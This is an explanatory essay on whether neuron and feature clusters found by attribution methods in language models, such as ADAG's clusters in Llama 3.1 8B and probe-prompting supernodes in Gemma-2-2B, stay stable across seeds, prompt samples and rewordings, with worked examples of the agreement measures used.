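# Whether functional clusters found by attribution methods are stable across seeds and prompts

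## What a functional cluster is and what it means for one to be stable

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of these parts or more, too many to explain one at a time, so researchers group the parts that seem to do the same job and name each group. These groups are called functional clusters. For example, when a model answers "Austin" to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an analysis might find one cluster that represents Texas and another that raises the score of capital cities as the next word.

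A cluster is stable if it turns up again when the researcher uses different prompts (the texts given to the model), restarts the analysis from different random numbers, or retrains the model from scratch. A cluster can be stable against some of these changes and not others, and whether it counts as stable also depends on how one scores the agreement between two runs. A name like "Texas" suggests that the cluster is part of the model, which holds only if the cluster is stable.

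### The parts of a language model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer first applies several attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's, and then an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler kind of neural network), which works on each token separately. Heads and MLP blocks both add their results to the token's vector, where later layers can use them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

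An MLP block consists of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each possible next token.

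Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often address this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network they train on the larger model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). Each entry is a feature, with a direction in activation space and a strength on each token. Unlike neurons and heads, which are parts of the model itself, features come from a second round of training with its own random start.

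### Three routes to a grouping

Attribution methods score each unit of a model (a neuron, head or feature) by how much it contributed to a given output. The researcher keeps the high-scoring units, which form a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that the researcher thinks produces the behaviour. Adding weighted edges for the units' effects on one another gives an attribution graph. The units in a circuit all contribute to the same behaviour but can have different functions, so researchers often group them by function into supernodes, which are functional clusters shown as single nodes in the graph.

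People have mostly done that sorting by eye. A clustering algorithm can do it instead if it has a numerical description of each unit, and the choice of description determines what "the same job" means. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron by the input tokens that drive it and the logits it raises or lowers. It then uses spectral clustering, which converts a table of pairwise similarities into coordinates and runs a standard algorithm, k-means, on those coordinates. K-means places k centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Arora and colleagues choose the number of clusters, k, by hand.

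A sparse dictionary, the full set of features that an SAE has learned, also groups neurons. Each feature's direction usually involves many neurons, which form a group. These groups overlap because one neuron can take part in many features, whereas k-means puts every unit in exactly one cluster. Researchers can also cluster the features themselves.

### The attribution score as an estimate of ablation

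The direct way to measure what a unit contributes is ablation: set its activation to zero, run the model again and see what changes. For 400,000 neurons that takes 400,000 runs per prompt. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them from one forward and one backward pass. Let M be the quantity to explain, say the logit of "Austin", and let a be the unit's activation. The basic attribution score is

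α = a · ∂M/∂a

The derivative ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M changes as a changes slightly. For a larger change δ, a first-order approximation assumes that the rate stays constant:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ · ∂M/∂a

Ablation changes the activation from a to zero, so δ = −a, and the predicted fall in M is a · ∂M/∂a, the attribution score. Attribution patching uses the same approximation to estimate the effect of replacing a with a′, the unit's activation on a "corrupted" prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name. In this case, δ = a′ − a.

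The estimate is exact when M is linear in a. If M = 3a and a = 2, the score is 2 × 3 = 6, and ablation lowers M by 6. Curvature makes the estimate inaccurate. If M = a² and a = 2, the score is 2 × 4 = 8, but ablation lowers M by only 4.

Errors of that size occur in language models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, plotted the estimates against exact patching and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with a slope implying that the estimates were about double the true effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects in each of fourteen model-task pairs. The error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. They traced most of it to nonlinear steps later in the network rather than to the unit itself. Adding the second-order term,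 ½δ² · ∂²M/∂a² for a single activation, removes the error in the a² example completely. In their experiments it usually reduced the error, and applying it in five small steps cut the error on one GPT-2 task from 18% to 3%. But on a similar task in another model, applying it in a single large step raised the error from 22% to 47%.

A cluster's total attribution does not reliably predict the effect of ablating the whole cluster, even when each unit's score is exact. Suppose M = ab, with a = b = 2. Each unit has a score of 4, and ablating either one alone lowers M by 4. Ablating both also lowers M by 4, although their scores add up to 8.

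### What can change from one run to the next

The attribution formula has no random component. The model, the prompt and M determine the activation and the gradient, so a second run gives the same score apart from rounding. Exact patching is also deterministic. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that for one input and one corruption, a researcher can compute a component's effect exactly by running the network with and without the corruption. So a claim that a cluster is "stable across seeds" means little unless we know what the seed controlled.

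| What changes | What the researcher does | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model seed | Trains the model again from other random weights | Architecture, and usually the training data |
| Dictionary seed | Trains the SAE again from other random weights | The model and its activations |
| Clustering seed | Restarts k-means from other centres | The model, the units and their descriptions |
| Sample of prompts | Draws other examples of the same task | The model and the method |
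| Wording | Rephrases the prompts or changes the template, the sentence pattern with slots to fill | The model and the task |
| Settings | Changes a threshold, the number of clusters or the kind of corruption | The model and the prompts |

For a pure attribution method, a seed can at most select the prompts or generate random corruptions. For spectral clustering, it also sets the starting centres, so two runs can produce different clusters from the same scores. In an SAE, the seed changes the units themselves. Paulo and Belrose isolate this effect by training two SAEs with different seeds on the same data in the same order, and many features still fail to recur. A new model seed changes the whole model. Neuron 512 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 512 in the other, so any comparison must begin by deciding which units correspond.

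The units a method selects can depend on which prompts are sampled. A researcher who averages a unit's score over 100 prompts usually wants to estimate its average over all prompts of that kind. Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as this kind of estimation and measure how much the result changes when the sample does. Selecting units with a cutoff adds to the instability. If a method keeps the top 20 units, and those ranked 18th to 23rd have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the averages can change which of them make the list.

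Averaging over more prompts reduces sampling error, but not disagreement that comes from wording or settings, because changing those may change what is being tested. For example, replacing one name with another tests which units carry the person's identity, while adding random noise to the prompt tests something broader. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier findings that the choice of corruption alters which components a method recovers, that different contrasts for the same task can yield systematically different circuits, and that circuits from one fixed template do not always carry over to paraphrases. Some of this variation is a fault in the methods, but some may be correct, if a model really does process two phrasings differently.

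### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of overlap between two sets of units is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose two runs each return a circuit of 20 units, and 10 units appear in both. The two circuits contain 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 distinct units, so the index is 10/30, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit recurred. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum mean index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings of the prompts for reporting a circuit as stable. Two circuits of 20 units would need to share at least 18 to reach 0.8.

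The index is not corrected for chance overlap. If the method picked its 20 units from 10,000 candidates, two random sets of 20 would share 0.04 units on average, so an overlap of 10 is strong evidence that the agreement is not due to chance. But if there were only 40 candidates, such as 40 attention heads, random sets would share 10 on average, which gives an index of 0.33. The index also depends on circuit size. A circuit of 20 units contained in a circuit of 40 has an index of only 0.5, even though the two runs may differ only in their threshold.

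Clustering algorithms return a partition, a division of all the units into groups, and the labels are arbitrary: cluster 3 in one run may be cluster 7 in the next. The adjusted Rand index avoids the labels by looking at pairs. It counts the pairs of units that share a cluster in both partitions and compares the count with what chance would give:

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

If one run divides six units into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} and the next divides them into {1,2,4} and {3,5,6}, units 3 and 4 have swapped clusters. Each partition puts 6 of the 15 possible pairs together, but only two pairs, (1,2) and (5,6), are together in both. The number expected by chance is 6 × 6/15 = 2.4, and the maximum is 6. The adjusted Rand index is therefore (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4), or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance even though four of the six units stayed put. A swap lowers the index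 much less when clusters are large. The same swap between two clusters of 50 leaves it at 0.92.

The adjusted Rand index also requires both partitions to cover the same units. When two sets of prompts yield different circuits, researchers can compute it only on the units the circuits share. A high value then means that the shared units kept their grouping. A Jaccard index should accompany it because the adjusted Rand index doesn't measure how many units dropped out.

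Features in two separately trained dictionaries have no shared identity, so researchers must compare them by similarity. They usually use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the features point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A researcher can match each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but several features may then be matched to the same one. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Nearest-neighbour matching matches both A1 and A2 to B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.8, even though A1 and B1 are the most similar pair.

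Every feature receives a partner this way, even if the match is poor, so the researcher must also set a cutoff. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared if it gets the same partner when matched by encoder directions as when matched by decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. They found that nearest-neighbour matching gave nearly the same results.

These measures all describe how much actual runs agree. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, seek a guarantee instead. They call a unit's membership stable if it stays the same under any combination of up to r additions, removals or substitutions in the set of examples. To establish this, they run a circuit-finding method on many random subsets and keep only the units on which the runs agree strongly. If each run drops every example with probability 0.9, and a unit has more than a 95% chance of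 inclusion, their formula guarantees that the unit stays included after any five edits. The procedure leaves units without a clear majority undecided. The guarantee applies only to the result of the vote, not to a single run of the underlying method. It also covers only changes to the examples, so a different corruption or a retrained model can still change which units are included.

### Stability, truth and uniqueness

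A method that makes the same mistake every time is stable. Zhang and Wang found an example in the GPT-2 circuit for predicting which of two people in a sentence receives something. One attention head ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates the head's effect more than fourfold. Repeating the calculation on the same prompts will give the same rank, so a circuit built from the top 20 heads will leave this one out each time.

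Runs can also agree because they share something other than the model. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched features between SAEs from neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They later learned from the team that trained those SAEs that all of them had started from the same random seed, which probably explains part of the study's success.

Clustering theory has a neat case of a stable wrong answer. In *Clustering stability* (2010), von Luxburg considers data with three clumps, two of them close together, and a version of k-means that always finds the best solution. If the researcher asks for two clusters, the algorithm merges the two neighbouring clumps every time, given enough data. The result is completely reproducible, and the number of clusters is wrong. (Ordinary k-means, which can get stuck in inferior solutions, is less consistent on the same data.)

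Clustering can be unstable even when the data have structure. Von Luxburg distinguishes "jitter", where a boundary shifts a little from sample to sample, from "jumping", where the algorithm reaches a quite different solution, mostly because of its random start. If the data form two well-separated clumps and k-means is set to find three clusters, then with a sensible choice of starting centres it splits one clump in about half the runs and the other clump in the rest. The partitions disagree, but every run keeps the two clumps apart. These results apply to around ten compact clusters, and von Luxburg doubts that they extend to a hundred, so they are only a partial guide to clustering neurons, where Arora and colleagues test 16 and 64 clusters.

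Sometimes several groupings are equally good. Four equal clumps at the corners of a square divide into two clusters just as well by a horizontal cut as by a vertical one, and no amount of further data will make either cut better. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence and the criterion together do not determine a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it for circuits in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Then they listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each as a separate network. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations.

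Such a network is tiny and has only one task, which may limit how far the result generalizes. Training the network on several functions at once did reduce the number of explanations, up to about four functions, but making the layers larger raised the median count from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. The same search found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

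Instability and non-identifiability can each occur without the other. A program that checks the XOR circuits in a fixed order and stops at the first one that works will always return the same one of the 85, while a unique best answer can look unstable if the researcher uses too few prompts. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the instability they measure in language models as consistent with non-identifiability but not as proof of it. More prompts or a better estimator will reduce instability that comes from noise. If several answers are equally good, the researcher needs either a stricter criterion or a decision to accept any of them. The 2025 paper considers accepting any of them, since someone who wants only to predict or control a model's behaviour may not need a unique explanation.

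## Neuron clusters built from attribution profiles in Llama 3.1 8B

ADAG (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs), a pipeline from the research lab Transluce, traces, groups and labels neurons without human sorting. Arora and colleagues apply it mainly to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about 460,000 MLP neurons. Their main test set has 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model must identify the state from the city, then the capital from the state. Researchers had already picked out neurons for these steps by hand. Some of ADAG's 64 clusters resemble the hand-made groups, and ablating a few of them changed the model's answer. The ablated clusters are therefore relevant to the answer, but a second run might still divide the neurons differently.

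### Scoring and selecting the neurons

The tracing method comes from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). This method, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the basic attribution score, activation times gradient, but computes the gradient through a simplified version of the model. The model first processes the prompt as usual. To compute the gradient, RelP then replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a constant, taken from what that step did on this prompt. For example, Llama's neurons use the function x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88, so RelP treats the function as 0.88x. RelP also treats the attention weights, which determine how much a head copies from each token, as constants.

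Llama's neurons also multiply two weighted sums together. In the earlier example M = ab, with a = b = 2, the scores add up to 8 although M is only 4. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, so each factor scores 2 and the scores add up to M. However, ablating either factor changes M by 4, so each score is only half of that effect.

RelP can be far more accurate than ordinary attribution patching. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar (2025) compared both methods with exact patching on the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large. The correlation with exact patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. Neither method has a random component.

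ADAG explains the sum of the model's five highest logits and keeps every neuron whose score exceeds 0.5% of that sum. In the earlier paper, this cutoff left 257 neurons on the Dallas question, after the researchers manually excluded 12 neurons from all circuits. They then chose 23 of the 257 for their meaningful descriptions and sorted those into six groups, whereas ADAG has to cluster every neuron that passes the cutoff.

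### Comparing two neurons

For each prompt, ADAG describes a neuron by two vectors, which together form its attribution profile. The input attribution has one entry per token of the prompt and estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from that token. The output contribution has one entry for each of the five logits and estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered it. Writing a for the neuron's activation, xᵢ for the vector of token i and yⱼ for logit j, the entries are

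input attribution: xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution: a · ∂yⱼ/∂a

Researchers who group neurons by hand usually look at the texts that activate each neuron most and at the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues found that this approach can miss distant influences. When they sampled 128 neurons from each layer, the eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. An attribution profile covers the whole prompt except the marker that opens the text. But it describes only what a neuron does on the prompts used, so even a perfectly reliable clustering of the capitals data might not match a clustering of the same neurons on other data.

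ADAG compares two neurons by the cosine similarity of their input attributions and, separately, of their output contributions. It sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two numbers by their harmonic mean:

2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

Suppose two neurons respond to the same tokens but have different effects, with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1. The harmonic mean of the two similarities is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, while the plain mean is 0.5. Neurons must therefore be similar in both inputs and outputs to count as similar. If the output similarity were −0.1, the harmonic mean would be zero and the plain mean 0.4.

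This strictness makes the harmonic mean sensitive to errors in the smaller similarity. Raising the output similarity from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the harmonic mean from 0.18 to 0.33, but the plain mean only from 0.5 to 0.55.

Finally, ADAG averages each pair's similarity over only the prompts where both neurons passed the cutoff. If a pair scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on three prompts, its similarity is 0.3. If one of the neurons had narrowly missed the cutoff on the last two, the similarity would be 0.6. Pairs that never pass on the same prompt get zero. Two neurons that have the same function for different states, say one for Texas and one for Ohio, may therefore count as completely dissimilar because no question involves both states. This probably helps explain why so many of ADAG's clusters are specific to one state.

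### From similarities to clusters

The result is a table A of similarities between all pairs of neurons. Spectral clustering first rescales it so that neurons with many strong similarities do not dominate. With D as the diagonal matrix of A's row sums and I as the identity matrix, ADAG computes the normalized Laplacian

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

and takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron the k coordinates on which k-means runs.

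Arora and colleagues compared this procedure with several alternatives on the capitals data, using three measures. Size variation is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, so zero means all clusters are equally large. The silhouette measures how well separated the clusters are. For each neuron, it is (d₂ − d₁) divided by the larger of d₁ and d₂, where d₁ is the neuron's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and d₂ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the table gives averages. An opposed pair is two neurons in the same cluster whose output contributions have opposite signs for every logit. Each cell gives the value for 16 clusters, then for 64.

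| Method | Size variation | Silhouette | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean, normalized) | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Plain mean, negatives set to zero, normalized | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalized | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Plain mean, negatives set to zero, not normalized | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
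| K-means on the joined profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward's method on the joined profiles | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined profiles | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

The last three methods join each neuron's two vectors end to end and cluster the results directly. They do badly on every measure. A size variation of 7.12 over 64 clusters would result if one cluster held about 90% of the neurons and the other 63 shared the rest equally. (Ward's method starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union increases the spread least.)

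ADAG's advantage on opposed pairs comes partly from how it computes similarity. Two neurons with opposite effects on every logit have a negative output similarity on every prompt, so their combined similarity is always zero, and they can share a cluster only through their similarity to other neurons. The plain mean without normalization has a better silhouette than ADAG, reaching 0.27 at 64 clusters, but its cluster sizes are much less even and it has more opposed pairs. Arora and colleagues chose the harmonic mean as the best compromise, which is reasonable if the aim is to steer the clusters. None of the three measures shows whether the same clusters would reappear on a second run. A lopsided clustering might reappear more easily, because most neurons would fall into the same huge cluster each time.

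### Low silhouettes and movable borders

A silhouette of 0.19 means that a typical neuron is on average only 19% closer to the rest of its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. At 0.07, it is only 7% closer. A slightly different similarity table, such as one from a few other prompts, could make another cluster the nearest for many neurons. Since these figures are averages, some neurons lie even closer to a border, and some may already be nearer to a neighbouring cluster. The higher value at 64 clusters doesn't show that those clusters are more stable than the 16, because smaller clusters are usually tighter but have more borders between them.

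The silhouette describes how well separated the clusters are in one partition, not how much two partitions agree. A poorly separated clustering can be reproducible if one solution is better than all the others and the algorithm always finds it. Low values are a reason to rerun the clustering and check whether the partitions agree.

A follow-up study also suggests that many neurons have no obvious group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used ADAG's code to trace 100 questions about capitals in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. They replaced spectral clustering with a language model that read a description of each neuron and either assigned the neuron to a group or left it out. It grouped only 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of features from a sparse dictionary. The comparison is slightly biased against neurons, because the study kept about 148 of them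 per question but only 45 features, and so probably included more marginal units. Even so, if most neurons in Llama's circuits are equally hard to place, k-means has to assign them based on slight differences.

### Where a second run could differ

A seed would normally affect only one part of the clustering, the random start of k-means. A common implementation of spectral clustering, scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.spectral_clustering*, runs k-means from ten random starts by default and keeps the best result. Ten starts make a bad solution less likely, but with 64 clusters the best of ten could easily differ from the best of another ten. Only fixing the seed guarantees the same result. The ADAG paper does not name its implementation. The example call in Arora and Wu's *TransluceAI/circuits*, the public code for ADAG, sets the number of clusters and the harmonic mean but no seed, though the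 function may fix one internally.

The hand-picked number of clusters, k, was 64 for the capitals data, 20 for a set of prompts about medication and 256 for addition problems. In ADAG, k is also the number of coordinates, so going from 64 clusters to 63 removes a dimension from the space in which k-means works. This change would not necessarily just merge two clusters and leave the rest unchanged.

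The cutoff and the prompts interact because a neuron that narrowly passes or misses the cutoff changes which prompts enter the averages. The attribution target can also shift. On the Dallas question, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, so the other four tokens share at most 3.5%, but all five logits count equally in the sum. If two unlikely tokens are nearly tied for fifth place, a small change in wording could swap them, replacing one term of the target and one entry of every neuron's output contribution.

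Sampling error is probably worst for neurons that respond to a single state. If two neurons occur together on only one question, their similarity is based on that question alone, but ADAG gives it the same weight as a similarity averaged over all 50. If a new sample left that question out, neurons that pass the cutoff nowhere else would drop out of the clustering. Sampling error should be smaller for the medication prompts, because they are about 150 variants of one text and most pairs probably occur together many times. But those clusters have only 9 to 51 neurons each, so reassigning a few neurons could change a cluster considerably.

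The ADAG paper reports no repeat of the clustering with another seed or another sample of prompts, in either the main text or the appendices. The closest test is a run on a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which again produced a broad cluster for capitals, clusters for single states and a cluster that suppresses state names. This suggests that the same kinds of cluster recur, but the two models have no neurons in common, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular neuron would stay in the same cluster. The error margins on the medication results reflect the 50 responses sampled for each condition, all with the same clusters. The researchers also report no measure of overlap between the 64 clusters and the hand-made groups, which they use only to test the labels. The two groupings differ in at least one way, since the hand-made groups keep "Dallas" and "Texas" apart, while ADAG has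 a single "Dallas Texas" cluster.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Arora and Wu report that tracing takes 10 seconds per prompt on a single GPU, which comes to a little over eight minutes for all 50 questions. Restarting k-means would not require new tracing.

### One clustering, probably labelled twice

ADAG's last stage labels the clusters. One language model, the explainer, proposes descriptions of the tokens that drive a cluster. Another, the simulator, predicts each token's attribution from a description alone. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true values. It does the same for the output contributions, then uses another model to condense the two chosen descriptions into a label of a few words. On eight hand-made groups, the automatic descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's for inputs (0.774 against 0.779) and better for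 outputs (0.812 against 0.648).

A good score is not evidence that the grouping is right. Patel and colleagues scored their groups with a related test, in which a language model had to pick the one group member from ten candidates. On addition problems the model succeeded 87% of the time, but only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism.

The ADAG appendices label the capitals clusters twice, once beside the ablation results and once in a list of full descriptions. The cluster numbers match, but the labels often differ. "Not" in a label means that the cluster lowers the logits in question.

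| Cluster | Label beside the ablation results | Label in the list of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | western state capitals | Montana capitals |
| C35 | Alaska Anchorage | Alaska Anchorage |
| C36 | Los Angeles California | state tokens |
| C44 | Dallas Texas | Texas Dallas |
| C51 | not[Warwick geography] | not[factual answers] |
| C59 | not[southern capitals] | not[major capitals] |

The list and the ablation results probably come from the same clustering run, although C0 looks like a cluster that changed between two runs. A run from a new random start should have scrambled the cluster numbers, but they match closely. The ablation results cover 34 of the 64 clusters and mark 12 of them "not". The list marks 17 of the 64 "not", including all 12. If the numbering were random, the probability of this overlap would be about 2 in a billion.

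The full descriptions also fit the other set of labels. The list calls C59 "not[major capitals]", but its description covers Georgia, Tennessee, Texas and Florida and their capitals, all of which are southern. The description of C51 mentions Rhode Island, where Warwick is. Only C36 clearly doesn't match, because its description says it promotes the names of many states. But that description may be poor, since among the three questions with ablation results, C36 appears only in the one about California, as a "Los Angeles California" cluster should.

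The code makes relabelling easy because it saves the clusters to a file and writes descriptions and labels in separate steps. It also has several modes that give the labelling model different information. Cluster C16 in the medication data has two different labels, "medical pronouns" in the paper's text and "urgent medication reminders" in its table.

The most likely explanation is therefore that one clustering was labeled twice. The paper does not confirm this, and a second run with the same seed on almost the same data might also have kept most of the numbers. Either way, the labels are not evidence of whether the clusters are stable across seeds, whether they changed, as C0's did from "western state capitals" to "Montana capitals", or stayed similar, as they did elsewhere.

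Clusters from different runs have to be compared by their neurons, because labels are unreliable for matching them. "Not[geography answers]" is C55 in one list and C16 in the other, and matching by label would pair two different sets of neurons.

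## Groups of features in attribution graphs when the question is reworded

ADAG clusters neurons, but most attribution graphs use learned features as their nodes. Rewording a question changes neither the model nor the feature dictionary, so each feature keeps the same index and researchers can count how many features two graphs share. For short factual questions, the published overlaps average 0.29 to 0.47 on the Jaccard index. These figures probably reflect changes in subject as well as wording.

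### Transcoders and the graphs built from them

The features come from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. Instead of rebuilding the vector it receives, a transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, write the approximation as

MLP(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b

where x is the input, fᵢ is the activation of feature i (zero for nearly all features), dᵢ is the feature's direction and b is a constant vector. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP blocks. Without this option, a concept that persists through ten layers might need ten features, and the graph would show ten nodes for one concept.

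To build an attribution graph, researchers put the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks and fix the attention weights and normalization at their values on the prompt. One feature then affects a later one through a linear path, with strength

w = d · J · e

Here d is the first feature's direction, e holds the weights with which the second feature reads the residual stream, and J is a matrix describing how the layers in between carry a change forward. For a cross-layer transcoder, w is a sum of such terms, one for each layer that the first feature writes to. On this prompt, the first feature contributes w times its activation to the second. J contains the attention weights, so it changes with the prompt even though d and e do not.

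A feature's influence combines its effects along all paths to the output. Researchers rank the features by influence and keep the top ones until their combined influence reaches a set fraction of the total, then prune the edges in a similar way. Even after pruning, the graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B typically still has 600 to 5,000 features.

People first grouped these features by hand. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making the graphs and a viewer on the website Neuronpedia. An annotator reads the texts that activate each feature and pins similar features together as a supernode. Patel and colleagues estimate that this takes one to two hours per graph. The public annotation of the Dallas question groups just over 20 features into five supernodes.

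### Grouping features by their response to probe prompts

Probe prompting, which dates from November 2025, replaces the annotator with fixed rules. The current account is by Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. A language model picks out the main concepts in the question and writes four or five short texts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". These are the probe prompts. The pipeline records where and how strongly each feature fires on them, then gives the feature the first role in this list whose condition it meets:

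| Order | Role | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dictionary | Peaks on the same single token in at least 80% of the probe prompts |
| 2 | Say X | Peaks on function words such as "is" or "the", fires much more weakly on content words, and sits in layer 7 or later |
| 3 | Relationship | Fires across much of the text, so that (peak − mean)/peak has a median below 0.45 |
| 4 | Concept | Sits in one of the first four layers or peaks mostly on content words |

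The pipeline excludes any feature that meets none of the conditions. It names dictionary and concept features after the content word on which they fire most strongly, such as "Texas". It names a "Say X" feature after a nearby content word, usually the next one. Features with the same role and name form a supernode, unless their role or name is consistent across fewer than 60% of the probe prompts.

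Several prompts are necessary because a single prompt can be misleading about what a feature does. On the Dallas question, feature 74108 in layer 20 fires only on the final "is", with an activation of 3.6, and looks like a detector for that word. On the probe prompts it fires on "is", "as" and "the", and its activation reaches 62.9 on a "the" just before "capital". The pipeline therefore names it "Say (capital)".

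The grouping depends on which probe prompts the language model writes, although it has no clustering seed to vary. One feature in a graph about Edward Hopper's *Nighthawks* fires at 21.4 on "Hopper" and at 13.5 on "painting". Without the two probe prompts that mention Hopper, the naming rule would probably label it "painting" and put it in a different supernode.

The cutoffs in the table seem less of a problem. When Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main cutoffs by 10%, between 0.05% and 1.5% of features changed role, although they do not regard this as a formal sensitivity test. But the roles fit the data only roughly. When K-means with four clusters was run on the same summary measures, its adjusted Rand index with the rules was about 0.51 overall, and between 0.24 and 0.60 in the separate domains. A statistical criterion for choosing the number of clusters gave about ten.

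### Overlap between graphs

Birardi and Paulo tested stability on 97 entities in four domains. The questions ask for the capital of the state containing a city, the author of a book with a given character, the founder of the company behind a product, and the first name of a painting's artist. For each entity, they wrote five differently worded prompts with the same answer and built a graph for each prompt. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between feature sets for all layers, early layers, and late layers. The last two columns show how many of the features that occur in two graphs are in the same supernode in both, and how many are in unrelated supernodes.

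| Domain | All layers | Early | Late | Same supernode | Unrelated supernodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| Books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% | 39.7% |
| Products | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% | 18.4% |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% | 19.1% |

Two graphs of equal size share about 63% of their features when their index is 0.465, and about 44% when it is 0.286. The overlap is significantly above chance in every domain, but with a dictionary of about 2.5 million features, it takes little overlap to exceed chance.

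These figures do not cleanly test rewording. Five phrasings of a question form ten pairs, so 97 entities would give 970 comparisons between phrasings of the same question. Birardi and Paulo report 1,592 pairs, which is exactly the number of pairs of different entities within the four domains (the 50 US entries alone give 50 × 49/2 = 1,225). The index for US capitals therefore probably compares the features for different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland.

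A worked example in the paper supports this reading. The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 148 features, while 55 appear only in one and 62 only in the other, so the index is 148/265, or 0.56. Birardi and Paulo call this pair an outlier, at about the 93rd percentile for US capitals, which fits the mean of 0.465 across pairs of entities.

The overlap between two wordings of the same question could be higher, because the answer is the same and its features may recur. It could also be lower if each entity's feature set pools all five phrasings, since pooling would hide differences between the phrasings. The paper does not separate the two effects.

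The contrast between layers makes sense if the questions are about different entities. Early features mostly respond to the words of the question, and questions in one domain share many words. Late features tend to promote a particular answer, and a feature that promotes "Austin" should not appear when the answer is "Sacramento", so low overlap in late layers is partly expected. Paintings are an exception, because their overlap is slightly higher in the middle layers (0.311) than in the early ones, and Birardi and Paulo cannot explain why.

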